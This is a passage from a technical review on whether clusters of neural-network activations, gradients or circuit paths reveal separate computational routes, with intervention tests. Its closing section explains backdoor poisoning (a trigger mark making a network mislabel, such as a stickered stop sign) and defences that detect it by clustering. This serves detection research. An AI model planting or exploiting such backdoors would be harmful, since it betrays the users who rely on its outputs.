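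Some of the same researchers then studied whether such groups have recognisable functions. In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) defined 576 narrow abilities, such as distinguishing two senses of a word or recognising correct facts of a certain type. For each ability, they identified the units whose activity best predicted the right answer and counted how many fell into each of 16 experts. If 40 such units were scattered at random over 16 experts of equal size, each expert would contain about 2.5 on average, so finding 15 in one would be strong evidence of concentration. The hypergeometric distribution gives the exact probability of such a count arising by chance.

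In Switch Transformer, a model trained with built-in experts, 35% of results were significant for word meanings, 26% for facts and 22% for tasks. With the same units in random groups, the proportions were 23%, 5% and 0.3%. The random groups are needed as a comparison because the test treats the abilities as independent. The same units often do well on many pairs of word senses, so a random group that contains them looks specialised, which explains the high figure of 23%. The researchers found a similar concentration in an ordinary T5 after dividing its units by the earlier method. Disturbing 3% of the experts, chosen by function, brought performance close to random guessing. The functions of the experts had largely settled after about 15% of training, compared with 75% for individual units.

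This does test whether specialised units share groups, but it started from labelled abilities and did not look for groups of inputs. A follow-up, *Unlocking Emergent Modularity in Large Language Models* (2023), compared the use of experts across eight language tasks. Sorting the units by their incoming weights revealed clear blocks in their activations. However, one expert was active in all eight tasks. Another was used heavily for one paraphrase task and one test of logical entailment but hardly at all for another task of each kind, so the routes didn't simply follow the type of task.

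### Subjects and answers in language models

In *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024) searched for density peaks in Llama and Mistral models. They used 9,181 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and recorded the vector of each prompt's last token at every layer. They compared three conditions:

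- Zero-shot prompts contain only the question.
- Few-shot prompts begin with up to five example questions and their answers.
- The fine-tuned models had extra training on such questions and received zero-shot prompts.

This study did test for clusters. As in the work on ResNet152, the algorithm merges peaks that are not clearly separate, so it can return a single peak. Here it uses a significance test to decide which peaks to merge. The early results for few-shot prompts changed little when the researchers made this test stricter or dropped it.

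With five examples in the prompt, Llama 3 8B had 77 clusters at layer 4. In 75 of them, more than 80% of the questions were on the same subject. The adjusted Rand index between clusters and subjects reached 0.82, compared with less than 0.27 for zero-shot prompts. Peaks for related subjects were also close together, such as medicine and biology, or mathematics and physics. After about layer 16, the number of peaks fell to between 10 and 20.

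Part of the early clustering may come from repeated text. The researchers drew their examples from a set with only five per subject. If each prompt used examples from its own subject, which the paper implies but doesn't state, then all five-example prompts on a subject contained the same examples. Their last tokens could then cluster because most of the text was the same, whether or not the model had identified the subject.

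Fine-tuning mainly changed the second half of the network. In Llama 3 8B after fine-tuning, four or five large clusters held more than 70% of the questions between layers 20 and 30, and over 90% of the questions in each cluster had the same answer letter. With few-shot prompts, a single cluster held about 70% of the questions in the last layers, although accuracy was similar. A model can therefore answer about as well without separate clusters for its answers. In Llama 3 70B, few-shot prompts also produced clusters by answer.

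These results differ from those for ResNet152, where clusters for individual classes appeared only near the output. But the recorded vectors contain the total of everything earlier layers have added to the token, not the activity of the units in one MLP block, so they show what information separates the prompts but give little evidence about which units processed them. Density is also hard to estimate above about 15 to 20 dimensions, and the estimated dimension peaked at 21 in the fine-tuned Llama 3 8B.

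### Grouping predictions by their gradients

An input's gradient gives a more direct record of which weights matter for a prediction. It lists how much the loss would change with a small change to each weight:

gᵢ = ∇θ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where θ stands for all the weights, xᵢ is the preceding text and yᵢ the next token. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that two predictions with similar gradients probably use the same part of the network. Their wider hypothesis is that models learn discrete pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, and that larger models perform better because they have learned more of them.

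"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" looked for quanta, the discrete skills it proposes that networks learn, in the smallest Pythia language model. It took 10,000 tokens that the model predicted with at least 90% probability and computed the gradient of the model's loss on each one. It then used spectral clustering to divide the tokens into 400 groups, based on the angles between their gradients. Many groups were easy to recognise. One contained predictions of the next number in a sequence, even though the numbers differed.

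Most groups, however, consisted largely of predictions of the same token. The gradient calculation starts from the loss on that token, so two predictions of the same token can have similar gradients even if the model reached them in different ways. Michaud and colleagues inspected the groups by hand and found that the predictions in a group usually also shared a reason.

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" assumed clusters rather than testing for them, since it set the number of clusters in advance and had no independent way to choose it. Its method also assumes that each prediction depends on one quantum (a discrete piece of knowledge or skill), an assumption described there as "likely unrealistic". Its comparison of models of different sizes suggested that most tokens depend on several quanta.

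Michaud and colleagues also examined the sizes of the groups. If quanta exist and explain how performance improves with model size, the sizes should follow a power law with an exponent of about −1.08. They measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, which fits the prediction only loosely. Simulated data with many dimensions and a lot of noise also produced similar-looking curves. They acknowledge that learning may instead be a smooth process without discrete units.

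### Different routes to the same feature

Circuit methods trace how individual components affect one another. Many use a transcoder, a wide network trained to reproduce an MLP block's output from a small number of active features. The transcoder's features are often easier to interpret than the MLP's hidden units.

In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) developed CircuitLens to find out whether the same feature activates for different reasons. For each feature, they sampled 100 pieces of text that activate it. For each text, they listed the earlier features and attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention block) that contributed most to the activation. They removed any that appeared in too few of the texts, then compared the lists by Jaccard similarity and clustered them with DBSCAN.

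This encoding is close to a computation path because it records the components that led to a result. Texts with similar meanings can belong to different clusters if the model processes them through different components.

| Layer of Gemma 2 2B | Average clusters per feature |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 |
| 7 | 4.5 |
| 12 | 2.8 |
| 21 | 2.95 |

The low number in layer 0 is expected, because the only earlier components are the attention heads in the same layer. The middle layers have many more possible combinations. Layer 12 also had the largest share of features for which DBSCAN treated every text as an outlier.

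DBSCAN doesn't need a preset number of clusters and can find one group or none, so this method doesn't fully decide in advance whether the texts cluster. But the result depends on how similar two lists must be to count as neighbours. Golimblevskaia and colleagues report no comparison with randomly shuffled lists, and they say the settings need more study to avoid splitting the texts into too many groups. An average of 4.5 clusters is therefore not yet evidence of that many distinct routes.

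### Paths within image circuits

Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) clustered the paths themselves in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, a study of how image models recognise abstract ideas from concrete signs, such as "angry" from a picture of fire. They used 3,000 icons and trained transcoders for two models, CLIP and DINOv2. The transcoders were fairly accurate substitutes for the MLP blocks, as replacing all 12 in CLIP lowered its accuracy on the icons only from 74.3% to 72.9%.

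For each image, the researchers traced the positive contributions back from the final score. At each step, they divided a component's credit among the features that contributed to it, in proportion to their contributions, much as in layer-wise relevance propagation. For example, if two features contribute 3 and 1 to a component with a credit of 0.8, they receive 0.6 and 0.2. A path is a chain of features from the image to the score. The researchers kept the paths with the most credit, which left 199,140 paths in CLIP, from 2,308 of the images.

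Ding and colleagues described each path by the kinds of concept along it (colours and shapes, objects, abstract ideas or written text), then grouped the paths with k-means. They tried every number of clusters from 2 to 28, but no number was clearly best across the silhouette score and two other measures. They concluded that the paths form a "relatively continuous" space and chose 20 clusters because that number was practical to inspect.

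One group of paths did form an isolated cluster. In images that consisted mainly of a written word, these paths began with colours and shapes and ended with text. Ding and colleagues interpret this as a separate route for reading. But they clustered these images separately from the icons without the target word, so the cluster is separated only from other paths in the same kind of image. The labels may also contribute to this separation, because the method gives a feature a concept label only if another AI model has marked that concept as present in the image. A feature can therefore count as textual when an image contains text and as something else when it doesn't. In DINOv2, the shift towards text was much weaker.

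Each image contributed an average of 86 paths, so one image can follow several kinds of path at once, and even a clear cluster of paths would not mean that the images form groups. Adding noise to the features on the paths with the most credit made CLIP much less confident in the right answer, while the same amount of noise in random features had far less effect. This shows that the high-credit paths matter, but they were chosen by credit and not by cluster, so the result doesn't test whether the 20 groups correspond to different computations.

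## Do separate clusters show that the network computes differently?

Separate clusters in a layer don't show that the network computes differently for each one, because the groups can already be present in the layer's input and go through the same computation. For example, suppose a layer has a single ReLU unit that computes y = 2x for positive inputs. If half the inputs lie between 0 and 1 and half between 10 and 11, the outputs lie between 0 and 2 and between 20 and 22. These outputs form two clusters, but every input uses the same unit and the same weight. The layer doubles every distance, which leaves the Hopkins statistic, the dip and the silhouette score unchanged. With ten such layers in a row, each input would also follow one of two perfectly consistent cluster paths.

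Separate routes can also exist without clusters. The absolute-value network has two separate routes but no gap between its activation vectors. Clusters are therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for separate routes.

What has to be shown is that different units matter for different clusters, and that takes an intervention. For a set of units S and a cluster c, the damage is

D(S, c) = accuracy on c in the full network − accuracy on c with S silenced.

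If clusters A and B have separate routes, silencing A's units should damage A much more than B, and silencing B's units should do the reverse. One of these effects alone is not enough evidence. In the y = 2x layer, setting the only unit's output to zero changes the low outputs by at most 2 and the high outputs by at least 20. The unit therefore looks specific to the high cluster, but no other unit shows the reverse effect. Setting the unit's output to its average, 11, instead changes every output in both clusters by between 9 and 11.

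The damage also needs to be compared with the damage from random sets of the same size, much as Berisha and colleagues compared matched routing with random routing.

### Deleting the units tied to one cluster

Kerby, White and Moon (2024), in *Exploring higher-order neural network node interactions with total correlation*, deleted groups of units and measured the effect on each cluster of inputs. Their method looks for units whose values depend on one another. Total correlation measures this dependence:

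TC = Σᵢ entropy(Xᵢ) − entropy(X₁, …, Xₙ),

where Xᵢ is the value of unit i and entropy measures how unpredictable a value is. TC is zero if the units are independent. Two on/off units that always agree, and are on half the time, have an entropy of 1 bit each and 1 bit together, so their TC is 1 bit.

The researchers divided the MNIST test images into 20 clusters with k-means and trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 units. They chose one cluster and searched for a few factors, each a weighted sum of the layer's values, that explained most of the total correlation within that cluster. For each factor, they deleted the units that shared the most information with it, usually 50 units but 80 in one case, and measured accuracy on all 20 clusters. Before any deletion, accuracy ranged from 96.6% to 99.6% across the clusters.

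| Cluster used to choose the units | Layer | Factor | Clusters most affected | Main digits in them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (fours and nines) | First | 1 | 2, 10, 16 | 4, 9 |
| 16 | First | 2 | 1, 2, 5, 10, 16, 17 | 4, 6, 9 |
| 16 | Second | 1 | 2, 10, 16 | 4, 9 |
| 16 | Second | 2 | 1, 2, 10, 16 (small effect) | 4, 6, 9 |
| 12 (eights and threes) | First | 1 | 12, 13 | 3, 8 |
| 12 | First | 2 | 2, 10, 12, 13, 16 | 3, 4, 8, 9 |
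| 12 | Second | 1 | 4, 12 | 3, 5, 8 |
| 12 | Second | 2 | 4, 9, 12 | 3, 7, 8 |

The results for factor 1 in the first layer come close to the two-way pattern. One set of 50 units mattered mostly for fours and nines, and another mattered almost exclusively for two clusters dominated by eights. This is the best evidence here that different inputs depend on different units.

This evidence does not support a separate route for each cluster, though. Clusters 2, 10 and 16 contain almost all the fours and nines in the test images, and performance on all three dropped together even though k-means had separated them. Units chosen from a cluster of fours and nines also mattered for sixes.

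Kerby and colleagues report no comparison with random deletions, which matters because fours and nines look alike and almost any damage might make the network confuse them. Clusters 2, 10 and 16 were among the most affected in five of the eight deletions, including one whose units came from the cluster of eights and threes. However, one deletion of 50 second-layer units, a quarter of the layer, had little effect on any cluster.

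The choice of clusters and units also limits the conclusion. The clusters came from the images' pixels rather than a layer's activations. The search for factors included the network's class scores, so it favoured units linked to particular classes. Because the researchers measured accuracy by cluster rather than by digit, the drop in accuracy in cluster 12 could have been mainly among its 468 eights or its 177 threes.

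Deletion can also miss a route if other units carry the same information. The same study measured this redundancy as total correlation in ten pairs of networks, with one network in each pair trained with dropout. In the second hidden layer, total correlation averaged 98.1 with dropout and 51.9 without. When a layer has many near-copies, silencing a few units may do no damage even if the network normally uses them, so a small effect is weak evidence that a cluster doesn't depend on those units.

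### Paths that preserve the output

Other interventions, such as Yulong Wang and colleagues' gates, remove as many units as possible while keeping the output the same. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, found that the remaining units do not necessarily carry the information that decided the original output.

Removing one unit can switch on another, which is a problem because the pruned network may reach the right answer through units that were inactive in the original network. For example, suppose a unit receives 2 from one source and −5 from another. The sum is −3, so the unit is inactive. If pruning removes the source of the −5, the sum becomes 2 and the unit turns on.

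To show how far this can go, the researchers designed an algorithm that deliberately looks for such paths. It estimates how much each unit matters from its activation and gradient:

sᵢ = |aᵢ · ∂f/∂aᵢ|,

where f is the network's output. It then repeatedly removes the unit with the lowest score above zero, which spares the silent units. They applied it to VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet photographs and kept 10% of the units. About 69% of the units that remained had been silent in the original network.

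This is deliberately a worst case. With Wang and colleagues' method, the share was about 8% when every gate started at 1, but the paths drifted further from the originals when the gates started at random values. Khakzar and colleagues think the small drift when gates start at 1 explains why Wang's group found meaningful paths.

They also generated images that maximized the output when only the units on a path could be active. For a photograph of figs, with 2% of units kept, most pruned paths gave images that resembled noise. The exception was the path from gates that started at 1.

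Khakzar and colleagues recommend choosing units by their contribution in the unaltered network. One version uses the score above. Another adds up the gradient as the layer's activations grow from zero to their actual values:

cᵢ = aᵢ ∫₀¹ ∂f(αa)/∂aᵢ dα.

A silent unit always contributes zero, so it cannot be part of the path. These paths produced recognisable figs. The researchers also used the paths to mark the important pixels in each image, then removed those pixels and retrained the network. The results were much better than when they applied the same scores directly to pixels, which suggests that the selected units respond to relevant parts of the image.

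These tests examine one image at a time, so they don't show whether images fall into groups with different paths. But they suggest that anyone who clusters gates could easily check how many of the selected units were active before pruning.

### Similar distances, different units

Clustering tests based on distances cannot show which units create the distances. Suppose one layer has clusters around (3, 0) and (0, 3), with a different unit active in each, and another layer has clusters around (1, 1) and (4, 4), with both units active in both. The centres are 4.24 apart in each layer, so if the clusters also have the same shape and width, a dip test on the distances gives the same result for both layers.

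Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, created a similar contrast in trained networks. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, some normally and some with an extra term in the training objective that made units preferring the same digit respond more alike. This term clustered the units, not the inputs. The table compares 20 networks of each kind.

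| Measure | Normal training | Clustered units | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, similarity to normal networks | 0.958 | 0.961 | No |
| CKA, similarity to normal networks | 0.976 | 0.976 | No |
| Similarity in the arrangement of units | 0.958 | 0.502 | Yes |
| Overlap of contributions, second convolutional layer | 0.902 | 0.889 | No |
| Overlap of contributions, fully connected layer | 0.463 | 0.407 | Yes |
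| Links between units with the same preference, second convolutional layer | 0.277 | 0.501 | Yes |

RSA and CKA measure how much two networks agree about which inputs are similar. By these measures, the clustered networks were as similar to normal networks as normal networks were to one another. But the clustered networks' units were more specialised. In the fully connected layer, the classes shared fewer of the units that contributed most, and in the second convolutional layer, units that preferred the same digit were more strongly linked.

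The overlap in contributions fell by only 12% in the fully connected layer and barely changed in the convolutional layer. This suggests a more modest difference between the two kinds of network than Bertram and colleagues describe when they call them fundamentally different inside. They estimated contributions from activations and gradients without silencing any units, and they say they don't claim to identify causal circuits. They also acknowledge that the extra term changed both how sharply units responded and how they were connected, so the experiment cannot separate these effects.

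The networks also did not match exactly. Accuracy was 98.6% with normal training and 98.3% with clustered units, a small but statistically significant difference. With an RSA of 0.96, the distances could still differ in ways that a clustering test might detect. Even so, the experiment shows that units with different degrees of specialisation can produce nearly the same pattern of distances.

### Class information without clusters

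*Is Class Signal Clustered or Routed* (Guo, He and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where each data point is a set of weights rather than an activation vector. The system stores each image as the weights of its own small network, which outputs the colour at any position in the image. A transformer, called the reader, then classifies the image from those weights. All the small networks start from the same weights, and the whole system trains together to make classification easier. This setup is a likely place for classes to form clusters in the weights, if they do so anywhere.

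The weights did not form clear groups. On Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten ImageNet classes, only 21% to 29% of an image's five nearest neighbours belonged to the same class when the weights entered the reader. In a late layer of the reader, 52% to 56% did. The late-layer figure closely followed the reader's accuracy, while measures of the original weights did not. The reader's computation seems to produce most of the class grouping here.

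The researchers also tried to force the weights of each class together during training. Agreement between neighbours was 25.7% in four versions of the system trained this way, compared with 23.8% in 12 others, but the reader's accuracy was 59.2%, compared with 61.7%. In a more closely matched comparison with several random seeds, agreement hardly changed and accuracy still fell by 3.3 percentage points. The fall in accuracy is therefore better established than the rise in agreement.

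Each unit in the small networks has incoming weights and a bias, and interventions then showed that the reader relies on the biases. Neutralising them lowered accuracy by 13.5 to 20.3 percentage points, whereas neutralising an incoming weight with similar variance changed it by at most 0.7. Shuffling the biases between images lowered accuracy by an average of 17.8 points, so the reader relies on each image's own biases.

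Guo and colleagues conclude that class information is "routed" and not clustered, meaning that it reaches the answer through particular parts of the weights and the reader's later computation. They do not mean that different images take different routes. The accuracy figures cover all classes together, so every class may depend on the biases equally. The experiment shows that a network can use information that forms no clear clusters, but testing for separate routes would require measuring the damage for each class or group of images.

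### A planted colour cue

Researchers can judge what clusters mean more easily when they have planted the cause themselves. To test their cluster-path method, Kroeger and Bindschaedler trained a small convolutional network to distinguish cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 images to which they had added a coloured patch. The patch was red for cats and blue for dogs with 90% probability. The network reached 96.5% accuracy on test images with the same pattern, but only 54% when the colours were random. Guessing would give about 50%, so the network had learned to rely almost entirely on the patch.

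Three cluster paths held 9,997 of the 10,000 images used to build the clusters:

| Path | Images | Cats | Dogs | Patch colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 → 1 → 1 → 1 | 4,578 | 52 | 4,526 | Blue, apart from two red |
| 1 → 0 → 0 → 0 | 4,572 | 4,531 | 41 | Almost all red |
| 1 → 0 → 0 → 2 | 847 | 416 | 431 | About 80 to 90 of each other colour |

The exceptions also fit an explanation based on colour. If the images that broke the rule received random colours, about 80 to 90 of them would be red, with similar numbers for each of the other colours. About half of those red images would be dogs, which is consistent with the 41 dogs in the red path.

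This is strong evidence about which feature the network uses. Randomising the patches is an intervention on the input, and it shows that colour causes the predictions. Clustering the paths identifies the same feature, even though k-means was given no information about the patches. Other methods also gave this result. For example, maps of the pixels that most influenced the output highlighted the red and blue squares and little of the animals.

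The evidence for separate routes is much weaker. In the first three clustered layers, images with other colours have the same cluster labels as those with red patches. Only the last layer, which contains the class scores, separates them. The network could produce these three paths by using separate units for red and blue. It could also produce them by using the same units for all the images, with high values for blue and low values for everything else, much as the y = 2x layer gives high and low outputs.

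The third cluster in the last layer may contain images for which neither score is clearly higher. To test whether the clusters reflect different computations, a researcher could silence the units that respond most to blue patches and check whether the predictions for red-patched images stay the same, then repeat the test the other way round. Clustering the raw pixels would also help, since the patches may already form colour groups there.

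### Two causes behind one label

Poisoned training data is another case where the cause of the groups is known. An attacker adds a small mark, called a trigger, to some training examples and gives them the wrong label. The trained network behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives the attacker's label when the trigger is present. This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor. For example, a network might classify a stop sign with a sticker on it as a speed limit sign. The network then gives real speed limit signs and stop signs with stickers the same label for different reasons.

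In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) look for these two reasons in the last hidden layer. They train the network on the suspect data, record an activation vector for each training example, and separate the vectors by label. For each label, they reduce the vectors' dimensionality with independent component analysis, a method for finding directions that vary independently, and then use k-means to form two clusters.

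K-means returns two clusters for clean data too, so they propose three ways to decide whether one of them is poisoned:

- **Relative size:** clean data tends to split into roughly equal halves. If an attacker has poisoned 10% of a class, one cluster should contain about 10% of its examples.
- **Silhouette score:** a high score suggests two real groups. If there is no clean data for comparison, they suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15.
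- **Reclassification:** they train a new network without the suspicious cluster and use it to classify the examples they left out. They divide the number that receive their given label by the number that receive the most common other label. By default, a ratio below 1 counts as poisoned.

If the new network classifies 90 left-out "speed limit" examples as stop signs and 9 as speed limits, the ratio is 0.1. This check is the most informative of the three because it tests whether the examples fit their label rather than how far apart the clusters are.

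The researchers tested the method on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews. K-means put poisoned and legitimate examples in different clusters more than 99% of the time. The silhouette threshold is low, since a score under 0.25 indicates a lack of structure on Guazzone's scale. The threshold is useful only because clean classes in these experiments scored lower still.

Later methods compare one group with two more formally. *Demon in the Variant* (2019) uses a small clean dataset to help separate what identifies a class from ordinary variation within it. It then applies a likelihood-ratio test to each class, based on

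Λ = 2 [log L(two groups) − log L(one group)],

where L is the likelihood of the vectors under a model with one or two normal distributions. Two distributions always fit at least as well as one, so only a sufficiently large Λ counts as evidence of poisoning. *PiDAn* (2022) applies the same kind of test to a single weight calculated for each example. A single skewed group can also produce a large Λ, so these tests still need clean or simulated data for comparison.

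*Poison as a Cure* (2019) clusters gradients instead of activations. For each example, it calculates how small changes to the input would affect the output, reduces these gradients to one dimension, and fits two normal distributions. The two distributions are nearly identical in a clean class but clearly different in a poisoned one. This difference identified the poisoned class in all 18 experiments.

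*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that poisoned and clean examples do not always form separate groups. A high silhouette score does not prove that there are two causes, either. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) applied activation clustering to backdoors that arise without poisoning, and many sets of clean images had higher silhouette scores than sets that included images with triggers.

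Even a correct detection doesn't show that the network processes the two groups by separate routes. Marked stop signs already look different from speed limit signs in the images themselves, so the clusters in the last hidden layer may reflect that difference. The trigger changes the network's answer, but it may do so through units that ordinary images also use. Chen and colleagues describe another defence, published by Liu and others in 2018, that comes closer to testing for separate routes. It removes units that are inactive on clean data until accuracy on trusted examples falls by a set amount. If removing only the inactive units disabled the backdoor and left other predictions unchanged, that would be good evidence that the trigger used a separate route.
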